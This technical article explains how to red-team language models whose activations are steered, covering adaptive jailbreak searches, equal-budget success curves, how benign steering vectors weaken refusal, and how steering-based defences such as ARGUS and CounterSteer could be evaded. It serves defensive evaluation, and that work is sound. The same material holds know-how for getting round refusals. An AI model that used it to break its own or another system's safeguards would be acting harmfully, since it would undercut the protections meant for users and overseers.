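All the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran have the same structure. For each harmful goal, the adversary proposes candidate prompts, scores the model's response to each, selects the best candidates, and updates how it proposes new ones. It repeats these steps until an attack succeeds or the query budget runs out.

The score has to measure more than whether an attack succeeded. If a model refuses nearly everything, a yes-or-no score would be "no" for nearly every candidate, which gives the adversary no basis for choosing among them. A graded score can separate a flat refusal from a reply that starts to help and then stops.

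An adversary that searches for attacks with a high judge score may find some that score well but don't succeed. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges are machine learning models themselves and can be fooled, so the researchers checked all of their successful attacks by hand. A tester who can't check every result by hand can at least use one judge to guide the search and a different one to count the successes.

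The four versions of the loop differ mainly in how they propose and update.

| Version | How it finds better prompts | Access needed | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uses derivatives to pick which tokens to change | Internals, or a close copy of the model | Very many model calls and a lot of tuning | Uneven |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an attacking model on the scores | Replies and a score | Hardware to train a language model | High in published tests, but less dependable than the standard image attacks |
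| Search | Has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far | Replies and a score | Hundreds of queries per goal | Good, but misses attacks that people find |
| Human | Relies on people's ingenuity | Replies, and ideally details of the design | Skilled people's time | Best as a group, with large differences between individuals |

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend the other three. Gradient attacks are unreliable because a prompt consists of separate tokens, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts like the pixels of an image, and because a small change in wording can change the reply unpredictably. Still, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, one of the two jailbreak defences in their study, almost as often as reinforcement learning.

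For a product with a developer-set vector, search is the sensible default because it needs only the access a customer has and costs the least of the three automated versions. Reinforcement learning is worth the expense if the developer is worried about well-funded attackers. The gradient version makes most sense where outsiders can get the weights.

Ordinary steering, h' = h + αv, adds the same vector whatever the prompt. A small change in h produces an equal change in h', so the gradient passes through the steering step unchanged. To run a gradient attack on the steered model, the tester only has to keep steering switched on when computing the gradient.

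The JSON rule that Stolfo and colleagues devised behaves differently. It replaces h with h + (z̄ − h·u)u, where u has length 1, so

h'·u = h·u + (z̄ − h·u) = z̄

The steered activation has the same value z̄ along u for every prompt, so the gradient along u is zero at that layer and position. This zero gradient is correct because the attacker cannot change that component.

Gradient-based attacks can miss ways around conditional steering, in which a defence measures the activations and steers only if the measurement crosses a threshold. A tiny change in the prompt almost never moves the measurement across the threshold, so the computed gradient doesn't reflect that a different wording could keep the steering off. The same problem made several image defences look strong until Athalye and colleagues worked around it. A tester can replace the threshold with a gradual slope when computing gradients,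 or use search, which doesn't need them.

### The steered model as the target

Whichever version the tester picks, they should run every candidate prompt on the steered configuration, with the decoding policy that users will get. If they search on the unsteered model and then replay the successful prompts on the steered one, they are back to testing with a fixed attack set.

If the product samples its replies, using greedy decoding during the search discards information, although it makes the scores nearly repeatable. Suppose one prompt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful reply and another has a 45% chance. Greedy decoding may return a refusal for both, so the adversary can't tell that the second prompt is far better.

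Sampling also makes a prompt's score depend on luck. The 5% prompt will sometimes succeed on its first try while the 45% prompt fails, and an adversary that scores each prompt once will keep the wrong one. Scoring promising candidates on several responses reduces these mistakes, but each response has to count as a query. When the search ends, the tester should score the winning prompt again on newly sampled responses. A prompt that came first among hundreds of candidates probably had some luck, so its score during the search will tend to overstate how often it works.

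The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and any content filters should stay in place if the test is meant to support a claim about the product. The filters should be off when the claim is about whether the steered model itself refuses, because a filter could hide the change that the test is meant to detect.

### Equal budgets and success curves

To find out what steering changed, the tester also has to attack the unsteered model. Both attacks should use the same goals, method, attacking model, judge and query limit, but the tester should develop the prompts separately for each model.

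Unequal budgets can create an effect or hide one. Here are some invented results for the same attack on both versions of a model:

| Queries allowed per goal | Unsteered ASR | Steered ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 50 | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| 200 | 55% | 58% | 3 points |

If the tester stops attacking the unsteered model at 50 queries but continues to 200 on the steered one, steering appears to make the model 28 points less safe. If the unsteered model gets 200 queries and the steered one only 10, steering appears to make the model 30 points safer. Neither figure is close to the result of any of the fair comparisons.

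Researchers also have to put equal effort into tuning attacks on the steered and unsteered models. A researcher who spends a week adjusting an attack until it works on the steered model, then runs it once on the unsteered model, has tested the steered model against a stronger adversary, even if the query counts are equal.

The table also shows why testing at a single query budget isn't enough. At 200 queries the two versions look almost equally vulnerable, so someone who saw only that row would conclude that steering hardly matters. The other rows show that steering makes the model much easier to break for an attacker who gives up early. Most of the attacks that succeed on the steered model would also have succeeded without steering, but with more queries. This difference is important for a developer who bans suspicious accounts quickly.

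A curve of success against queries costs almost nothing extra. For each goal g, the tester records T(g), the number of the query that first succeeded. The ASR at a budget of b queries is then

ASR(b) = (goals with T(g) ≤ b) / (goals tested)

Running one search per goal up to the largest query budget gives the whole curve of success rate against budget. Goals the attack never achieves stay in the denominator. The curve probably understates success slightly at small budgets, because a search planned for 200 queries can explore at first, while an attacker with only 10 would start with the approach most likely to work.

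### Utility vectors under attack

Xiong and colleagues ran the most relevant test so far of steering vectors that developers might use for ordinary purposes. They applied their compliance and JSON vectors to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, and the attacker could only send queries.

They first checked that the vectors were useful, with 100 harmless everyday prompts for compliance and 100 formatting prompts for JSON:

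| Measure | Gemma-7B-it | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, unsteered | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| Harmless prompts refused, compliance vector | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Valid JSON, unsteered | 69% | 61% | 63% |
| Valid JSON, JSON vector | 81% | 74% | 69% |

The compliance vector's benefits vary a lot between models. On Gemma, it fixed a real problem with refusals of harmless prompts. Llama-3 had refused only two of the 100 harmless prompts without the vector, so there was almost nothing to fix, yet its ASR on 400 direct harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%. A developer who saw both results would surely not deploy the vector on Llama-3. The other two models might have done better with steering strengths chosen for them, since the team reused the strength it had chosen on Llama-3.

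Next came three automated attacks, all of them versions of search. PAIR has a language model refine a prompt repeatedly in response to the target's replies. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once and dropping the unpromising ones. CoP combines several principles of persuasion, and members of the same team had published it the year before. Llama-2-7B-Chat faced all three:

| Attack | Harmful goals | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
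|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

Steering raised the success rate in every row. The CoP results are the most reliable because they cover 400 goals, on which the compliance vector gave the attacker 72 more successes and the JSON vector 47 more. The PAIR and TAP tests used only 50 goals each. Under PAIR, the JSON vector raised the number of successes from five to seven, which could easily be chance. The compliance vector's larger effects in these tests are more convincing, especially since they are in the same direction as its CoP result.

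CoP also had high attack success rates against the other two models. Its success rate against Gemma-7B-it was 93.5% with the compliance vector and 90.3% with the JSON vector. Against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 73% without steering and 93% with the compliance vector, according to an appendix.

The choice of attack mattered more than the steering. With the compliance vector on, Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR was 20% under PAIR and 95% under CoP. The different goals could explain some of this gap, but surely not most of it. A developer who had tried only PAIR would have thought the steered model was fairly safe.

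A strong attack also leaves less room for steering to raise the success rate. CoP already succeeded on 77% of the goals without steering, so steering could add at most 23 points, and the compliance vector added 18. The gap might have been wider at smaller query budgets, but the paper gives only one rate for each combination. Its appendix on settings covers the steering strength and layers but not the attacks' query budgets or the decoding policy. It is therefore unclear whether steering let CoP succeed on goals it would otherwise never have achieved or only reduced the number of queries it needed.

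The team also tried building a safer compliance vector. They paired 50 harmless instructions with compliance and 50 harmful requests with refusal. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new vector cut the ASR on direct requests to 5%, compared with 36% for the original vector and 4% for the unsteered model in the same set of results. Under CoP, the ASR was 76%, close to the unsteered 73%. The model still refused only 1% of harmless prompts. These results are encouraging but preliminary, and they cover only one model. Without the unsteered comparison, a reader could wrongly attribute most of the 76% to steering.

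Xiong and colleagues later revised their February 2026 preprint for ICML, a major machine learning conference. In the new abstract, they add vectors for truthfulness and reasoning to the list of those that weaken safety. They also write that benign steering "can erode" the safety margin, instead of "systematically erodes" as in the preprint's abstract. The softer wording fits the evidence better, because they tested only a few models and vectors, and the safer compliance vector did little harm.

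### Steering as a defence

Steering can also push a model towards refusing, or towards ignoring planted instructions. In these cases the developer is claiming that the vector adds protection, so the test needs an attacker who tries to get around the vector. Published tests vary widely in this respect.

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defends models that handle images, video and audio against instructions hidden in those files. It first checks the activations for signs of a planted instruction. If it finds any, it steers the model towards the user's request, and a final check blocks the answer if the steering seems to have failed. In the main tests, the share of planted instructions that the model carried out fell from 25.1% to 0.1% for images, from 28.2% to 0.1% for video and from 12.6% to 0.0% for audio.

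The attacker in these tests did not adapt. The team used different planted instructions to build and test the defence, which is good practice, but every test case used the same trigger phrase and the same simple instruction to print a random string of characters. The attack was also weak, working only about one time in eight on the undefended audio model. Covering the recording with random noise also reduced its success rate to 0.0%, but that doesn't show that noise is a robust defence, and the noise badly damaged the model's ordinary answers.

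An adaptive attacker would probably target the first check, since ARGUS doesn't steer when that check finds nothing suspicious. The check was 100% accurate on the test files, but every attack in them was nearly identical, so this result is little evidence that it would catch attacks worded to avoid detection. Lu and colleagues mention AgentTypo, an attack that searches for the most effective way to display planted text in an image, but they didn't test ARGUS against it.

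The defence in *Chain of Risk* bears more directly on whether a steered model refuses harmful requests. Li, Hou and colleagues compute a separate steering vector for each of twenty safety principles, such as preventing physical harm or protecting privacy. They apply a vector only when the prompt's activations are closer to the average for unsafe examples than to the average for safe ones. They call this steering "adaptive" because it responds to each prompt, but they did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

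They tested three open reasoning models on two fixed sets of about 2,000 prompts. One set came from the same sources as the data behind the vectors, and the other came from four different collections, including one of jailbreaks. On the second set, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave 632 unsafe final answers without steering and 348 with it. This improvement on unfamiliar prompts suggests that the vectors generalise. But the steered model still answered about one prompt in six unsafely, although no prompt was written to evade the steering. An attacker who searched for prompts that don't trigger the vectors would presumably do better.

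A steering defence can work well on familiar attacks and poorly on others. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing defence called AlphaSteer on a growing list of attack types and scored the harmfulness of Mistral-7B's replies. After training on three types that didn't include PAIR, the score under PAIR was 35.66%. When they added the remaining types, including PAIR, the score dropped to 7.77%. A tester who used only attacks from the training list would have seen only the low scores.

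The tests of CounterSteer went furthest in adapting the attack. Russinovich ran all three attackers described earlier against it, along with the attack generator from *AutoDojo* and a replay of attacks people had written for a public contest. The *AutoDojo* attacker succeeded 67% and 73% of the time on two undefended models, and 17.5% and 18.8% of the time with the defence on. None of the 2,052 replayed attacks worked, but a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the defence.

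Gradient attacks using the exact steering vector succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases, while the query-only search succeeded in 3 of 18. The samples are small and the cases differ, so this doesn't show that search is stronger. It does suggest that the gradient attacks' low success rate is partly due to the weakness of the method, and that testers shouldn't treat that rate as an upper bound on attack success just because the attacker had full access.

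CounterSteer was also less effective against attacks that keep the agent's intended action but change a detail, such as an email's recipient. For one class of attack, the search found blandly worded instructions that the fixed steering strength was too weak to stop. A fixed test set would have revealed this weakness only if someone had thought to include such wording.

Russinovich also doesn't count a low ASR as a success if the defended model stops acting on ordinary requests. Any test of a steering defence should do the same.

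### Signs of a weak adversary

A low ASR may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was poor, and a few checks help to tell which.

The curve of success against queries is the easiest to read. If it is still climbing when the budget ends, the measured ASR depends more on the budget than on the model. Suppose the ASR is 12% at 50 queries. If a quarter of the successes came in the last ten queries, the tester should extend the search or claim only that the model resists attackers who stop at 50. If the curve has been flat since query 20, the result is stronger evidence but still not conclusive, because the search may be stuck repeating variations on one idea.

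An adaptive attack should also succeed more often than sending the plain harmful request repeatedly with the same number of queries, since random sampling alone can produce a harmful answer. If it does not, the rewriting and selecting have contributed nothing, and the tester has in effect measured the randomness of the decoding.

An attack that rarely succeeds on the undefended or unsteered model, like the one used on ARGUS's audio model, is a weak test of a defence because there are few successes for the defence to prevent. Before relying on an attack, the tester can try it on a model that others have already broken and check whether it succeeds about as often as theirs did.

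Finally, somebody should try to break the model by hand. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, people found attacks that the automated search had missed. The researchers recommend giving human attackers the details of the defence. They also advise developers to attack their own systems, since the person who designed a defence is often best placed to see its weak points. The developer of a JSON vector, for example, knows which layers it changes and what it was meant to do. Few developers can recruit 500 contestants, but an afternoon of manual attacks is feasible for most. A single success on a goal that the search missed is enough to show that the automated result was too low.

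## Why steering weakens or strengthens refusal

An adaptive attack can take hundreds of queries per harmful goal, so a developer with twenty candidate steering vectors may have to choose which ones to test first. Two explanations of how steering affects refusal can guide that choice. One concerns the opening words of the reply, and the other concerns how the steering vector is oriented relative to the directions in activation space that control refusal. A developer with access to the model's internals can check both without running an attack.

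### The opening of the reply

Xiong and colleagues argue that the first few tokens of a reply largely settle whether it is a refusal. They split the probability of a reply y to a harmful prompt x into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

They call the first factor the "refusal gate". An aligned model puts most of this factor's probability on openings such as "Sorry". The second factor reflects "autoregressive inertia", their term for the model's tendency to continue as it began. If a JSON vector makes a reply open with a curly bracket, the reply skips the usual start of a refusal, even though the vector wasn't meant to affect safety.

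A hypothetical example shows how much a reply's opening could matter. Suppose 1% of replies that open with a refusal are harmful, compared with 70% of all other replies. If the model opens with a refusal 95% of the time, its overall rate of harmful replies is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 70%, or about 4%. If steering lowers that 95% to 60%, the overall rate rises to about 29%, even though the model continues each kind of opening as before.

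To look for this effect, Xiong and colleagues measured how far steering changes the next-token probabilities at each position in a reply. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the two versions of the model give to token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two versions agree exactly.

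To get harmful replies to measure on, they had a different model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, answer the HarmBench requests and kept the 125 answers that the benchmark's classifier judged harmful. They then ran these and a set of harmless answers through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, with and without steering. For both the compliance vector and the JSON vector, the divergence was largest over the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off.

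This pattern fits the opening-token account, but KL divergence measures only the size of a change, not whether it makes refusal more or less likely. Suppose a model opens with "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here" with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Steering that changes these to 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10 makes refusal less likely, while steering that changes them to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 makes it more likely, yet D ≈ 0.07 in both cases. In the paper's sample replies, agreeable or JSON-like openings do replace refusals. A tester can measure the shift by adding up the probabilities of the common refusing openings with and without steering, which takes very little computing.

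The later positions are also hard to interpret. By then, both versions of the model have been given the start of a harmful answer written by Mistral, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the steered model would continue its own reply.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested the importance of the opening more directly. The experiment used a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and leaves the model to continue. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. Kwon then added a vector that represents harmfulness at different positions in the reply, to see where it would bring refusals back:

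| Where Kwon added the vector | Refusals |
|---|---|
| First token only | 9% |
| First half of the reply window | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window | 41% |

The window covered the planted words and the next 18 tokens. The early part of the reply matters most, but the first token alone has little effect, so a tester should look at the probabilities of whole opening phrases. Random vectors of the same length restored about 14% of refusals on average, so some of the 42% probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the harmfulness signal. The results by position come from only one very small model.

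Kwon found that the planted words had a similar influence on a version of the model that had never had safety training. When the model could no longer use those words in processing the early part of the reply, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. This suggests that inertia is an ordinary feature of predicting text and would be hard to remove through training.

### A refusal score

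The geometric account treats refusal as a threshold on a score. Let w be a direction in activation space that points towards refusal. The score of an activation h is the dot product ⟨w, h⟩, and the model refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. A prompt's refusal margin is the amount by which its score exceeds that threshold. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so

new margin = old margin + α⟨w, v⟩

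If ⟨w, v⟩ is negative, steering lowers every margin by the same amount, and the prompts with the smallest margins fail first.

Suppose three harmful prompts have margins of 0.4, 1.2 and 2.4, and that ⟨w, v⟩ = −0.8. The model stops refusing a prompt when its margin reaches zero, which happens at α = 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0. Suppose also that a jailbreak lowers each margin by 0.8, the same amount as steering at α = 1.

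| Prompt | Original margin | Jailbreak alone | Steering alone (α = 1) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

A tester who runs the jailbreak with three prompts on the unsteered model finds one failure, prompt A. A tester who sends the three plain requests to the steered model finds the same failure, so pooling the results still gives one failure in three. But an attacker who uses the jailbreak on the steered model succeeds on two prompts, including prompt B, which passed both separate tests.

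A model can also withstand a jailbreak and steering separately but fail when they are combined. If each lowered the margins by only 0.3, the model would still refuse all three prompts under either one alone, but it would comply with A under both. The effects of real attacks and steering vectors won't add up this simply, because the layers after the steered one transform the activations in complicated ways.

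When ⟨w, v⟩ is positive, steering strengthens refusal of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. Without steering, the model answers a harmless request with a margin of −0.4, but if ⟨w, v⟩ = 0.8, it refuses once α passes 0.5. Li and colleagues saw this on the Qwen models, where a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points partly towards refusal, sharply increased false refusals. A vector for self-awareness, which points away from refusal, reduced them.

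The formula for the new margin applies when α is constant. The JSON rule of Stolfo and colleagues instead computes a coefficient c for each activation. The margin then changes by c⟨w, u⟩, where u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, so the change differs from prompt to prompt.

### Evidence from a two-dimensional plot

Xiong and colleagues support the geometric account with an analysis of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A linear probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy at every layer of the unsteered model. They then plotted the activations at layer 30 using t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and drew a straight line between the two groups. Steering with the compliance vector put 60.8% of the harmful prompts on the harmless side of the line, and steering with the JSON vector put 58.2% there.

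This is weak evidence because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts distances and directions, so a line on the plot doesn't correspond to any threshold inside the model. Xiong and colleagues themselves call the boundary an "illustrative diagnostic".

The percentages also match the model's behaviour poorly. On harmful requests from another benchmark, SorryBench, the compliance vector cut the same model's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, according to a judge trained for that benchmark. The JSON vector only cut it to 83%. Yet the plot shows almost the same share of prompts crossing the line for both vectors. Applying the probe to the steered activations in the full space, where its score has a definite meaning, would be more informative.

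### Cosine similarity and attack success

Li and colleagues tested the geometric account across many steering vectors. They first estimated a refusal direction r̂ for each of six models. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They considered only candidates that could make the model refuse harmless prompts when added and that barely changed its other answers when removed. Of these, they chose the one whose removal left the fewest refusals of harmful prompts.

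They then compared r̂ with vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and a willingness to coordinate with other AIs. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For each vector they also computed how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) changed with steering strength:

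ASR slope = (ASR at α = 1.5 − ASR at α = −1.5) / 3

Finally, they fitted a straight line for each model to predict the ASR slope from the cosine. The table gives R², the share of the variation in slopes that the line accounts for. The two attacks are fixed templates. Prefix injection tells the model how to begin its answer, and refusal suppression forbids typical refusal wording.

| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
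|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The paper bases its main claim on prefix injection, where R² is at least 0.85 in five models and 0.02 in Qwen 3B. In the five models, vectors that pointed away from refusal raised the ASR and those that pointed towards it lowered it. Qwen 3B's result is only weak evidence against the claim, because steering changed its ASR under prefix injection by just 1.4 percentage points on average, so there was almost no variation for the cosine to explain. Under refusal suppression, the same model's R² was 0.88.

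The cosine is useful because a steering vector's effect on safety is hard to guess from the behaviour's name. For example, steering a model towards coordinating with other AIs generally made it refuse more harmful requests, which is consistent with the vector's positive cosine with r̂.

There are several reasons to treat these fits with caution. Each line is fitted to only nine vectors, all built from multiple-choice questions in the same way. R² measures how well the line fits those nine vectors, and fitting them is easier than predicting the effect of a new one. The ASR slope uses only the two extreme strengths, so a vector that raised the ASR from 4% to 20% at both extremes would have a slope of zero and look harmless.

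The fitted lines also differ greatly in steepness. Under prefix injection, each 0.1 drop in cosine is associated with ASR rising about 19 points faster per unit of α on Qwen 32B, but less than 4 points faster on Llama 7B, so a cosine that seems tolerable on one model may be dangerous on another. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap with refusal. Their results under the two attacks support this, but on plain requests the four Qwen models show no clear trend with size.

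### Removing the refusal component

A correlation leaves open whether the overlap with r̂ causes the change in ASR. To find out, Li and colleagues removed the overlap from each steering vector before adding it to the model:

v⊥ = v − (v·r̂)r̂

For example, if a JSON vector v is (2, −1) and the refusal direction r̂ is (0, 1), then v·r̂ = −1. Removing the component along r̂ leaves v⊥ = (2, 0), which still pushes towards JSON but no longer pushes directly against refusal.

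Removing this overlap reduced the average size of steering's effect on the ASR by only 11% on Qwen 3B and by 15% to 25% on the other models. On Qwen 14B under prefix injection, for example, the average fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The overlap therefore seems to cause some of the effect, but most of the effect remains without it.

The cosine predicts the effect well, yet removing the overlap changes little. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, in which case v⊥ can still interfere with those that r̂ misses. Later layers may also rebuild the removed component. The first explanation would reconcile the two results if vectors that oppose r̂ also tend to oppose the other refusal directions, because the cosine would then indicate a broader overlap. Under either explanation, removing a vector's refusal component doesn't guarantee that the vector is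 safe.

### STEER-BIND

Xiong and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by building a safer compliance vector, STEER-BIND, from equal numbers of harmless instructions paired with compliance and harmful requests paired with refusal. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ordinary compliance vector raised ASR on direct requests, and STEER-BIND avoided nearly all of that rise.

The geometric account can explain this result, depending on which replies were contrasted to make the vector. If each desired reply was contrasted with its opposite, the harmless half of the data would push the vector away from refusal and the harmful half would push it towards refusal. These effects would largely cancel, leaving ⟨w, v⟩ near zero and the model's refusals roughly unchanged. If compliance on harmless prompts was instead contrasted directly with refusal on harmful ones, the vector would point almost exactly away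 from refusal, and the account would predict a large rise in harmful answers. The paper doesn't make clear which contrast it used. Measuring the vector's cosine with the refusal direction would help distinguish the two cases.

Another possible explanation is that the vector did very little. With STEER-BIND, the model's ASR on direct requests, its ASR under the CoP attack and its refusal rate on harmless prompts all stayed within three percentage points of the unsteered figures. A vector with no effect would have produced much the same results. Gemma-7B-it would be a better test because it refuses far more harmless prompts without steering, which leaves more room for a useful vector to make a measurable improvement.

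### One refusal direction or several

The refusal score assumes that a single direction w matters for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gave the original evidence for this, but later work has disputed it. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, summarises a study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal.

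*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for eleven kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime and declining a request that is too vague to answer. On Gemma-2-9B-it, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the eleven had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing the safety direction left 30% to 50% of non-safety refusals in place.

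These results are compatible because a model can represent refusal in several dimensions and still respond to a push along one of them. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which examines methods for removing refusal from open models, reviews evidence on both sides and concludes that a multi-dimensional representation doesn't prove that several directions must be removed to stop a model refusing. But the other directions matter when checking a steering vector for side effects, because a vector can be at right angles to one refusal direction and still oppose another. A single cosine near zero is therefore only weak evidence that the vector won't weaken refusal.

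Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests that refusal might be concentrated in so few dimensions because of how the training refusals begin. If nearly every refusal in the training data starts with the same word, training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts in much the same direction. Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variation. For the first tokens of the training refusals, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if the refusals are split evenly among four first tokens.

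To test the idea, Labunets trained a one-billion-parameter model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different tokens that opened the refusals from 1 to 16. More varied openings spread the refusal activations over more dimensions, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals. If this holds for larger models, a single cosine should be most informative for models with formulaic refusals.

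### Recognising harm and refusing

The vector w is usually computed by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones. Aligned models generally refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so the resulting direction could represent whether a prompt is harmful, whether to refuse it, or a mixture of both. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't. The direction also depends on how it is extracted. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) notes that a linear probe often gives a more precise direction than a difference of means.

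*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found information about harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token after the instruction, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The two groupings didn't always match closely.

*Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie et al., 2026) estimated a recognition direction and a refusal direction at each layer. The two were almost opposite in early layers (cosine about −0.9) and nearly unrelated in deep ones. Adding the refusal direction made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 96% of a set of harmless instructions it had previously answered.

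Wu and colleagues also added the recognition direction while the models read ambiguous but innocent prompts, and counted how often each model took the prompt in a harmful sense. When Llama took a prompt that way, it refused only 9.5% of the time and usually wrote something dark with a warning. Mistral and Qwen refused more than 93% of the time in such cases. Recognising harm is therefore clearly separate from refusing in Llama, but in the other two models it still usually led to refusal.

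Some steering vectors may weaken refusal by making harmful prompts look harmless to the model, while others may leave its recognition of harm intact and weaken only its tendency to refuse. A tester who estimates the direction w from harmful and harmless prompts alone could miss the second kind. Estimating a second direction from refused and answered prompts takes little extra work and might catch them.

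### Using the cosine to rank vectors

The cosine ignores the length of the steering vector and the steering strength, both of which affect how far the refusal score moves. With w scaled to length 1, the quantity to rank by is

α⟨w, v⟩ = α × (length of v) × (cosine between w and v)

A vector with a cosine of −0.1 and a length of 10 moves the score twice as far as one with a cosine of −0.5 and a length of 1. The developer should compute this change in score at the layer where they add the vector, using more than one estimate of w, and first test the vectors with the most negative values. Xiong and colleagues added their compliance vector at nine layers, which would require a value for each layer. If a vector has a strongly positive value, the developer should check for false refusals. The vectors can also be ranked by how likely the model is to open its response with a refusal on a few dozen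 harmful prompts. A vector that ranks badly on either measure should be among the first tested.

The ranking can't replace the test because it shows how far steering moves the score but not how many prompts are close enough to the threshold to fail. A shift of −0.3 removes every refusal if all the margins are below 0.3, but none if the smallest margin is 0.4. An adaptive attacker also looks for wordings that reduce the margins, whereas Li and colleagues measured the link between cosine and ASR using plain requests and two fixed templates.

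A vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is near zero can still weaken a model's safety. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which Korznikov and colleagues weakened models' safety by steering in random directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so a ranking by cosine would have put those vectors among the last to test.

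## Measuring risk across steering strengths

After choosing which steering vectors to test, a developer needs to know how the attack success rate (ASR) changes with the steering strength α. They can find out with a sweep, which means running the same test at several strengths and plotting the results. Testing at one strength is not enough, because the ASR can be very different at a slightly higher or lower strength.

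### A sweep of six models

Li and colleagues tested their nine steering vectors on six models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both unmodified and with each of their two template attacks. If they ran every combination once, the tests produced 99,000 replies.

On plain requests, steering usually changed the ASR by less than 15 percentage points, but the effects were larger under the template attacks. The largest changes in the study were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50, and both figures are the same in the version that Li and colleagues published in July 2026. Reversing the sign of α roughly reversed the effect, so a vector that made a model safer at α = 1.5 tended to make it less safe at α = −1.5.

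The preprint's opening example is Qwen 14B with the self-awareness vector, where ASR was 4% without steering, 42% with steering and 80% with steering plus a template attack. The example omits the ASR for the attack without steering, which is needed to work out how much steering added. If steering never raised ASR by more than 57 points in the study, the attack alone must have succeeded on at least 23% of the requests, so steering explains at most 57 of the 76 points between 4% and 80%.

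The 42% is also surprising because it is a rise of 38 points on plain requests, while this model's average change on such requests, across all vectors and strengths, was 3.3 points. One vector could be that unusual, but the result comes from a single run, so the experiment is worth repeating.

### A common scale for strength

The size of the push at α = 1 depends on the length of the steering vector, and its effect depends on how long the model's own activations are. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) To compare models, a tester can convert α to a relative strength:

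relative strength = |α| × (length of v) / (average length of the activations at that layer)

Suppose a steering vector has length 5 in two models, and the activations at the steered layer have an average length of 20 in the first model and 100 in the second. At α = 1, the relative strength is 0.25 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, so the same α is one-fifth as strong in the second.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale, setting every vector to length 1 and then multiplying it by between 0.5 and 2 times the average activation length, depending on the experiment. At a relative strength of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation, which is a very strong push.

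Li and colleagues did not rescale their vectors, so the greater sensitivity they report in larger models might only mean that those models' vectors were longer relative to the activations. Reporting the relative strength would help settle this.

Raw values of α can differ widely between papers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) plots results up to α = 200, and up to 2,000 in a test with rescaled vectors. Testers should still record the raw α, because that is the number in the product's settings.

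### Layers and token positions

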